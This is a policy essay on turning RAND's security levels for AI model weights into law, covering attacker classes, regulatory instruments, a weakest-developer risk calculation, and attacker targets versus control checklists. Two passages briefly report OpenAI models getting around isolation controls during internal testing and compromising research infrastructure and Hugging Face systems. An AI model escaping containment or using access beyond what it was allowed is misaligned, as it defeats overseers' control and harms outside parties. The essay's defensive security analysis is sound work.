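# Writing Security Levels for AI Model Weights into Law and Industry Standards

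## Model weights, security levels and the ways to make them a requirement

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model with only a modest amount of code and some computing hardware. European Union texts call them model parameters. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Most frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, keep theirs on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Since 2024, legislators, standards writers and industry groups have been trying to specify how well developers must protect these unreleased weights. Many of them have borrowed from a security scale published in 2024 by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States.

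### What a thief gains

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to find the chips, data and know-how needed to build an equal model from scratch. The thief does need to know the model's architecture (how its parts connect), but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

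Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer of them is easier to spot, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

Stealing model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The thief can duplicate the file, sell it or post it online, and after that nobody can get the copies back. By RAND's count, this had already happened to one model that was among the most capable at the time, or to two on a looser reading. RAND cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

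A developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts on its own servers, but these safeguards do not apply to a copy of the model running elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove this training too, as Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights. Models with published weights have a similar weakness, as CBS News described in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that publishes its weights has accepted that risk, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

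When a model's weights are stolen, the company that owns them loses an investment and perhaps its lead over competitors. If someone uses the model for cyberattacks or dangerous biology, it also harms people who never dealt with the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to buy too little protection. General security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND thought this was reasonable where an organisation mainly answers for its own economic health, but a problem where its security affects society at large. This is an argument for some shared requirement. How strict it should be is harder to decide, because strong protection slows research and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much slowdown is worth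 accepting.

Two related kinds of loss are easy to confuse with stolen weights. The first is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three US agencies had accused China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights because it yields an imitation of the model, but a law against the "theft of weights" might not cover it, since no file is copied. The second is the loss of algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training work, which an employee can give away in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gave these a separate five-step scale and relabelled the original one "weight security levels". A company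 could sensibly be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a legal text that requires "level 4" would need to specify which scale it means.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security industry specialists and staff of frontier developers. They used these interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting an unpatched software flaw or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribery, a compromised supplier, eavesdropping on faint signals from electronic equipment, and an armed break-in. The researchers found real-world uses of the great majority. They relied on expert judgement for the rest, which matters most for attacks that states keep secret.

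They then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The 2026 sequel by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprints the definitions unchanged.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
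| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

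The classes describe operations, so the same group can fall into more than one. A low-priority operation by a skilled gang counts as OC2. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

The experts next scored how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Eight of the 38 attacks looked infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores then guided the placing of controls, a control being one specific protective measure, such as encrypting stored weights. Each control went into the lowest security level at which the attacker in question could plausibly carry out the attack that the control blocks, and further rounds with the experts adjusted the result. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the five classes of attacker:

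- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs (OC1). A typical control is multifactor authentication, which asks staff for a second proof of identity besides a password.
- SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2). The developer keeps weights only on servers and never on laptops.
- SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). Even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult.
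- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4). Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the weight store.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). Except for copies in production use, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world.

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, and the burden grows quickly. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Yet the definitions become less confident at higher levels. A system at SL3 "can likely" stop its attackers, while a company at SL5 can only plausibly claim that its system will. If a legislator copied the SL5 definition into a statute, a company could comply by making a good argument that its system was secure, even if it was not.

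SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but already has access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the controls only partly overlap. A developer could therefore be well protected against outside hackers but poorly protected against its own staff, and a single grade would not show the difference. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, October 2026) reported that researchers saw an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access. That case concerned a recording device rather than model weights, but the vulnerability to insiders is the same.

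### What RAND did not decide

RAND offered the lists of controls as benchmarks that "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and expected to correct them over time. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, also calls the lists preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and says that they "roughly achieve" each level. RAND did not say which models need which level. Like the original study, the sequel describes the protection an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given asset against a given attacker.

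The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, which some wanted to cut to the low tens. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with existing products, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for it. The lower levels are therefore much readier to be written into rules than the higher ones, although the higher ones deal with the attackers that worry governments most.

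### Instruments, from promise to statute

A government or an industry might choose SL3 as its goal, meaning that developers should keep unreleased weights safe from insiders and crime syndicates. That goal could be written into any of seven kinds of instrument, and the consequences for a company that falls short depend on which one is used.

The weakest way to make a security level a requirement is a voluntary commitment, in which a company sets its own goal and announces it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 were early examples, and both tied stronger protection to more capable models. RAND designed its levels partly for such documents, which named attackers to keep out but lacked concrete plans for doing so. A company that misses its own target risks embarrassment, but it can also rewrite the target. Industry practice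 is slightly stronger. Several developers agree in writing on what a careful company does, and a company that does less has to explain itself to customers, insurers and perhaps a court judging whether it took reasonable care.

A technical standard turns the goal into requirements precise enough for an auditor to test. Standards usually are not binding until a contract or a law refers to them, which is why contracts and laws so often do.

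A disclosure duty legally requires a company only to publish what it does. A developer that truthfully reported protection at SL2 would comply, because a pure disclosure duty sets no minimum level of protection. Disclosure does let customers, journalists and regulators compare companies and catch false statements. A code of practice can include security commitments beyond disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the code for general-purpose AI can use it to help show that it complies with the law, while a company that doesn't follow the code must show compliance another way. The code's drafters first specified a RAND security level but later had each provider state which attackers it intends to stop.

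A government can also make a security level a condition of its contracts. The US Defense Department does this for its suppliers with a certification scheme called CMMC, and RAND included the scheme's highest tier in its SL3 benchmark as a future step. Such a condition affects only companies that want government contracts. Thiergart has suggested a related approach, in which developers that reach a given level get cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

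The strongest option is a statutory duty with penalties, which applies whether or not the developer wants anything from the state. A later RAND study of such regimes in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that they depend on capable institutions, verification of compliance and means of enforcement, as well as clear security requirements.

This order of force is rough. A large defence contract may influence a company more than a statute with a small fine, and lawmakers often combine instruments, for example by passing a statute that requires compliance with a technical standard.

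### What a drafter has to decide

The drafter first decides whom to bind. Frontier developers are the obvious candidates, but each law needs a threshold to define them, based on the computing power used for training, revenue or the model's abilities. The choice is harder because weights can be kept in different places. RAND considered five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation on another organisation's premises. A duty that falls only on the developer could fail to cover a copy held by another organisation.

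The duty can be written as an attacker-capability target, which specifies the kind of attacker a developer must be able to withstand, or as a control checklist, which lists the measures to put in place. RAND's work contains both, since its security levels are targets and its benchmarks are checklists. A text that cites "RAND SL3" without further explanation leaves it unclear which a developer must meet.

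The drafter next considers which existing standards to reuse. RAND's benchmarks draw on several. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the rules for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services sold to federal agencies. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. Reuse saves work and gives auditors requirements they already know, provided that standards written for documents and office networks also suit a terabyte-sized file that thousands of chips must read at once.

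The choice of instrument comes fourth because it depends on the earlier answers. A vague target may be enough for a voluntary commitment, but a regulator who wants to impose a fine needs terms that a court can apply.

Someone also has to provide assurance, meaning evidence that the protections exist and work, and doing so requires access to the developer's systems. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report. Anthropic disputed the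 description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against them.

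## Deciding whether one standard should bind every frontier developer

Governments could let each frontier developer choose how well to protect its unreleased weights, or hold all developers to one standard. The case for one standard depends on what happens when several companies have models with the same dangerous abilities and one company protects its weights poorly.

### The weakest-developer argument

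Much of the harm from stolen model weights falls on outsiders, so developers tend to spend too little on protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, gives the related example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in an AI system for use in a future war without hurting the company's profits in peacetime.

If five developers have models that are equally good at exploiting software flaws, a thief who wants that ability can try to steal it from the developer with the worst security. Further protection at the best-defended company then does little for the public. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem because one developer's measures are worth much less to society if the rest of the field does not take them too.

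Protection also takes money and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions to contain the model, but those restrictions also hinder theft. A less careful rival could have kept training in the meantime. Nevo expects any company that invests heavily in security to fall behind if the other market leaders don't do the same. Each company may therefore be willing to invest in strong security only if its rivals do too, and a rule binding all of them would remove the disadvantage of acting alone.

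Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further. It argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is easier to dispute because it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, which Anthropic has an interest in believing. The argument about theft does not depend on this one.

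### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's risk. Suppose five developers have comparable models, and call the chance that someone steals developer 1's weights in a given year p₁, developer 2's p₂, and so on. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in the year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

| Risk at each of four developers | Risk at the fifth | Chance of at least one theft |
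|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| 5% | 30% | 43.0% |
| 2.5% | 30% | 36.7% |
| 0% | 30% | 30.0% |

One weak developer nearly doubles the total risk, from 22.6% to 43.0%. If the other four halve their own risk, which might be very expensive, the total falls only to 36.7%. Even perfect security at all four would leave it at 30%. Reducing the weak developer's risk to 5% returns the total to 22.6%.

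Part of the difference is that the weak developer's risk can fall by 25 percentage points, while halving the risk at the other four removes only ten points between them. The gap is narrower per point, since taking one point off the weak developer's risk lowers the total by 0.81 points and taking one off a strong developer's lowers it by 0.60. So the argument also depends on the weak developer's improvements being fairly cheap. They probably are, because a company with a 30% risk is likely to lack basic measures and, on RAND's scale, the burden grows quickly with each level.

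Protecting every developer equally may still not protect them enough. If all five have a 5% yearly risk of theft, there is a 72% chance that at least one model will be stolen over five years. To hold the yearly chance of any theft to 5%, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 1%. More developers make this harder, since ten at 5% each have a combined yearly risk of 40%. OpenAI wrote in an April 2026 action plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay within a few leading American companies for long. If so, each company will need more protection even if its own model stays the same.

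### Correlated risks and unequal models

In practice, theft risks are correlated in a way that strengthens the weakest-developer argument. A group skilled enough to break into a well-defended developer could almost certainly break into a poorly defended one. In the extreme case, every thief who can rob a strong developer can also rob the weak one, so the chance of at least one theft is the weak developer's 30%. Halving the risk at the other four would then leave that chance unchanged, while reducing the weak developer's risk to 5% would cut it to 5%.

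Also, when four developers tighten their security, some of the thieves they turn away will try the fifth. If that raised the fifth developer's risk from 30% to about 37%, it would cancel the whole benefit of halving the risk at the other four.

Differences in capability can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the poorly protected developer's model is too weak to help with the attack in question, so a thief gains nothing dangerous by taking it. The relevant risk is then the chance of a theft from at least one of the other four developers, which is 18.5% if each has a 5% risk. Better security at the poorly protected company doesn't change that figure, but halving the risk at each of the other four lowers it to 9.6%. A drafter therefore has to define "comparable" by the dangerous ability. A company might trail its rivals on general tests and in hacking but match them in biology, and the weakest-developer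 argument would then apply to biological weapons but not to cyberattacks.

### Objections to a common standard

Openly released models may make the effort pointless. In the worked example, an open model of equal strength would count as a sixth developer with a theft risk of 100%, and the other five could do nothing to lower the total risk. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

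The months before open models catch up can still be useful, because software makers can spend them finding and fixing flaws before everyone has the same tools. But a delay helps only where someone can use it to prepare. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that automated defence could soften the effect of a stolen cyber model, but that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats are hard to build. The argument for delay also gets weaker as the gap closes, and Hedlin reports that it is closing. A sensible standard would stop applying to a model once an open model could do the same dangerous things. The EU code of practice already exempts models that are weaker than an open one.

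Another objection is that a single standard would weigh most heavily on small entrants, because much of the cost of security is fixed. A start-up needs round-the-clock monitoring and controlled access to its weights just as a large company does. Established companies might even welcome a rule that keeps newcomers out. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal framework and says it should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Anthropic wants whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses to try to spare smaller ones.

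An exemption based on company size would undercut the standard, though, because a thief would look for a small company with a frontier model and weak security. Exempting small companies makes sense when their models are also weak, but a capability threshold would already leave those companies out. A small company that trains a dangerous model needs help paying for security. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale secure data centres in the tens of billions of dollars, far more than a start-up could pay. Nevo proposes that the US government fund security research and small, highly secure pilot data centres, which could also house models found to need protection only after training.

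Legislators could also lock in today's security practices too early. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5, so a detailed law might make companies spend heavily on the wrong measures. Developers have run into this problem with their own rules. Anthropic used to list the controls future models would need, but has dropped this as "overly rigid". Google follows the goals of RAND's levels but not RAND's lists of measures, and expects the measures for each level to change substantially.

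The usual way to keep a standard current is to put the goal in the law and the measures in a document that experts can revise. Regulators then have more trouble proving a breach, and the measures still go out of date if the agency falls behind on revisions. Waiting also carries risks. Nevo wrote in 2025 that if the security of the United States came to depend on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. Nevo recommended developing the tools now, even if nobody deploys all of them immediately. That work can start before anyone settles the final standard.

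A common standard might also lead every developer to adopt the same design and share its hidden flaw. Suppose a flaw in shared equipment gives thieves a 2% chance each year of getting into all five companies at once, while each company's overall risk stays at 5%. The chance of at least one theft falls from 22.6% to 16.1%, because more of the thefts happen together, but the chance of losing all five models in the same year rises from about one in three million to 2%. This is an improvement if the first theft does nearly all the damage, but it could be much worse if each further theft puts a model in the hands of another hostile group.

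The shared flaw might instead add to the existing risks. In that case, a standard that cut the weak developer's risk from 30% to 5% would still reduce the chance of at least one theft, unless the flaw had more than about a 26% chance per year of letting thieves in. That seems high for a single flaw, although the comparison treats losing five models as no worse than losing one. Developers can limit the danger by meeting a common goal with different designs, but only partly, because many of them depend on the same suppliers with or without a standard. Nevo wants the US Commerce Department to map AI hardware and software supply chains, including where they depend entirely on a single source.

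The hardest objection to answer is that a national law doesn't bind foreign developers. If the developer at 30% is abroad, the law could reduce the total from 43% to 30% at best, and only by making the other four perfectly secure. The domestic companies would pay for this while their foreign competitor did not.

A national law can still protect the leading models, which are the most valuable targets because a state whose own companies have a comparable model has less reason to steal one. Anthropic would set security requirements according to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and says that members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A wider agreement could therefore make security cheaper for its members. Anthropic also urges countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and OpenAI's *Building standards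 for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. A country that benefits from lax rules would have little reason to join under either proposal.

### One level or one scale

A standard can apply to every frontier developer without requiring the same protection from each. It could set a uniform level, such as SL3, for all developers regardless of what their models can do. Or it could set a uniform scale, in which the required level rises with a model's abilities, so that two companies with equally dangerous models face the same requirement.

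A uniform security level is simpler to write and check, but it makes developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary protection and may be too low for the most capable models. A scale of levels deals better with differences in capability and the cost to small entrants. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and several other agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires. It follows the example of nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels.

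Google and Anthropic have each published part of such a scale as advice to the whole industry. Google's "level 2+" means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| What the model can do | Google's advice to the field | Anthropic's advice to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources or basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Level 2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
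| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | Level 2+ | No separate threshold |
| Speed up AI development well beyond past rates | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

Google and Anthropic agree about full automation of AI research, where a thief with enough computing power might quickly build far more capable models, but they differ about the stage before it. Google expects the acceleration at that stage to come from models working within larger systems, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own. It treats this as a reason against security levels that would substantially slow innovation. Anthropic treats a doubled pace of progress as seriously as full automation,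 provided that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely. A legislator who wanted one scale would have to choose between these views and decide how to handle cyberattacks, which have their own row in Google's advice but not in Anthropic's.

A scale also gives developers a reason to understate what their models can do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as one of the justifications for Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold meant very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A legal scale that left the decision to the developer would create the same incentive, and fines would add to it. Someone else would need to judge which level a model requires, or at least be able to challenge the developer's judgement. A workable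 scale also has to require preparation before the model reaches the threshold, because a developer cannot put SL4 in place on the day a test result comes back.

### What developers have said about common rules

OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 would legally require companies to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and insider-threat measures, and would attach enforceable consequences to safety obligations. It does not specify a security level, but it does call for common audit standards so that an audit in one jurisdiction could also be accepted in another.

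OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a cybersecurity blueprint of 21 October 2026, covers more companies. OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. This wider reach would help protect copies of weights on another organisation's servers. To explain why the whole industry needs stronger standards, OpenAI cites its own failure. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's controls were too weak, but less direct evidence for a common standard, since OpenAI could have tightened those controls by itself.

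The large developers differ more about who should enforce common rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a dangerous release, and a 15-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. Google prefers an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own compliance. In a 2023 document, Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead, and does not mention external audits. Pielemeier and colleagues also note pushback from competitors, advocates and governments.

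A company can easily say it favours regulation, and one that has already paid for good security gains if its rivals have to pay too, so developers' statements about what they will not do alone are more informative. Google recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but stresses that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It considers all its recommended levels to be of limited use to society unless the entire field applies them. Google may also accept a lower level for its own model if the protection matches what other developers give to models with similar capabilities. If two developers had such a clause, each could justify weak security by pointing to the other.

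Anthropic likewise says that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic now promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, defined as one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. It would then wait until it matched their protections. If Anthropic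 has no clear lead and one competitor is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it has not committed to one in the situation in the worked example.

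## Stating the duty: an attacker to withstand or a list of controls

A law can require SL3 by specifying how capable an attacker the developer must withstand and letting the developer choose the means, or by listing the controls the developer must use. A hybrid law states an objective, gives a default control that counts as meeting it, and lets the developer substitute another measure that works at least as well.

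Regulators in other fields face the same choice. Coglianese, a law and political science professor, classifies rules by whether they require means or ends, and whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. A prescriptive rule requires a specific action to address one cause, such as posting a hazard sign in certain colours. A performance-based rule requires a result, also for one cause. Attacker-capability targets are performance-based, because theft is only one way a model can end up doing harm. A general duty requires the overall result, for instance that a model never causes a catastrophe.

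The remaining type is management-based regulation, which requires a company to plan for the whole problem but lets it decide much of what the plan contains. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* uses cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to show that this can be effective. Developers' safety frameworks are plans of this kind. The EU code moved towards this type when its drafters replaced a named RAND level with a Security Goal that each provider sets for itself.

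In practice the types overlap. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a US court's 1988 observation that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* cites the US government's budget office, which considers it misleading to call something a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it. This could happen with an SL5 target if only one data centre design turned out to be secure enough.

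### A target written out in full

A complete target has four parts: the asset, the class of attacker, the period, and the chance of a theft that the rule tolerates. Take an invented developer, Marlow, with a model called M. The weights of M fill two terabytes, and 40 members of staff have access to them. A full target might read:

> In any 12-month period, there shall be at most a 5% chance that OC3 operations, including attempts by Marlow's own staff, obtain a usable copy of M's weights from any place where Marlow or its contractors keep them.

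The asset covers every copy because a thief needs only one badly protected copy. The law should reproduce RAND's definition of the attacker class as well as its label, because RAND treats titles such as "cybercrime syndicates" as examples and gives the definitions precedence over them. The definitions would need tightening too. OC3 covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten experienced professionals working for several months, and a court would have to decide how much "roughly" allows. Those months are how long the attackers work on one operation, not how long the developer must keep them out.

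Most published targets don't state a time period or an acceptable chance of theft. RAND's SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but RAND doesn't say how likely or over what period. Its feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and it points out that the overall chance of a success rises with the number of attempts. Suppose that "likely" means an 80% chance of stopping each operation, and that ten operations a year target Marlow. If their chances are independent, Marlow has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of stopping all ten, and so about an 89% chance of losing its weights within the year. To keep the yearly risk to 5%, it would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each operation. The attempts might not be independent, and if all ten operations depended on the same flaw, the yearly risk would be nearer to 20%. Two people could therefore agree that Marlow "can likely thwart" OC3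 operations and have very different levels of security in mind.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar gap across the industry. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". They note that RAND's levels would need probabilities attached to be fully quantitative. One framework's wording, "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", is even looser than those levels. The scores involve judgement and apply to what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

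A legislator may be reluctant to write "5%" into a statute because it looks like permission to lose the weights one year in twenty. But leaving the figure out doesn't remove the risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its protections, and that outsiders then find this implicit tolerance hard to challenge.

It is harder to produce a defensible figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses RAND's attacker classes as inputs to risk models, but each model covers a narrow scenario. In one, an OC3 group of about ten people with around $1 million attacks a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in a web application, seeking a ransom of about $100,000. An estimate for the full target for Marlow would have to cover all 38 of RAND's attack vectors and the ways attackers combine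 them.

### The same duty as a checklist and as a hybrid

Written as a checklist, Marlow's duty might read:

> Marlow shall keep a register of every copy of M's weights and store them only on dedicated servers. Staff shall reach the weights only through software that lets each account take out at most one gigabyte a day. Two people shall approve any change to that software. The security team shall review the access log daily, and an outside team shall test the system every year.

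Most of these measures are simplified from RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. The daily limit resembles one that RAND introduces at SL4, where hardware enforces it. At one gigabyte per account per day, a single dishonest employee would need 2,000 days to remove two terabytes. But a crime syndicate that took over all 40 accounts could remove the whole file in 50 days, and an OC3 operation can last several months. Marlow could therefore comply with the whole list and still lose its weights to the attackers the list was supposed to stop.

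A hybrid version could deal with this by starting from the objective:

> The objective is that nobody who controls staff accounts, whether an employee or an OC3 group, can take out a usable copy of M's weights within 12 months. By default, all accounts together can take out at most five gigabytes a day. Marlow may replace this limit with another measure once an independent assessor agrees in writing that it blocks the same attacks at least as well.

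At five gigabytes a day, copying the file takes 400 days, or less if the thief could compress it first. The freedom to substitute is useful here because RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A complete hybrid would also need objectives for other routes to the weights, such as bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins.

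### How the three forms compare

| Question | Attacker-capability target | Control checklist | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an assessor check it? | Only by judging an argument | Yes, item by item | Yes for defaults; by argument for substitutes |
| Does it survive new attack methods? | Yes | Only if someone revises it | The objective does; the defaults need revision |
| Can a developer comply with poor security? | Yes, by assuming few or weak attacks | Yes, through gaps in the list or careless operation | Yes, through a weak substitute |
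| Does the developer know what to buy? | No | Yes | Yes, with alternatives |
| Does it reveal defences? | Not the design, but it shows which attackers are out of scope | A public list reveals much of the design | Public defaults do; confidential substitutes need not |

Assessors have the most trouble with targets. A regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney, although The Regulatory Review notes that even this becomes difficult with hundreds of thousands of chimneys and pipes. Theft of weights is rare and easy to miss. If Marlow's risk of theft were 30% a year, Marlow would still have a 70% chance of going a year without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 5% a year would take 59 years without a theft, assuming the risk stayed constant and Marlow detected every theft.

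Marlow would therefore have to submit an argument estimating how many OC3 operations to expect each year and how likely each is to succeed, supported by attack tests and outside experts' estimates. A failed test attack is weaker evidence than it may seem. Marlow could also meet the target only on paper, by choosing convenient assumptions. If each operation has a 1% chance of success, two operations a year give a total risk of 2%, which meets the target, while ten give 9.6%, which doesn't. Nobody outside the attacking groups knows the real number of operations. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) advises regulators to look closely at how they would enforce a performance-based rule and each of its alternatives. An assessor enforcing a target for weights would probably end up examining controls anyway, using a private list of what good security looks like.

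The checklist calls for more ordinary evidence, such as the register, the software settings, the access logs and the report of the annual test. An assessor could also try to take two gigabytes out through one account. The checklist is also easy to satisfy only on paper. For example, a member of the security team could open the log every day without reading it, or Marlow could tell the outside testers to stay away from the weight store. RAND describes its benchmarks as the estimated minimum for each level, so they are better for identifying weak systems than for proving that a system is strong. A legal checklist copied from them would treat meeting that minimum as sufficient.

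The assessor could test the hybrid's default control by trying to exceed five gigabytes with several accounts at once. To judge a substitute, the assessor has to compare it with the default, and Marlow might offer something that sounds equivalent but serves a different purpose, such as an alarm that goes off after the file has left. RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so the assessor has to compare the two controls against each category separately. The assessor also has to know how much the default control contributes to security. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones contribute most, so assessors could easily disagree about what counts as equivalent.

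Targets adapt best to new attack methods. RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific protection to change rapidly, and assumed that some attackers already use methods unknown to security experts. Under a target, a developer has to respond to a new method without waiting for a regulator to revise a list. But an attack method discovered elsewhere could put Marlow in breach overnight, even if it had done nothing wrong. A fair law would give developers time to catch up.

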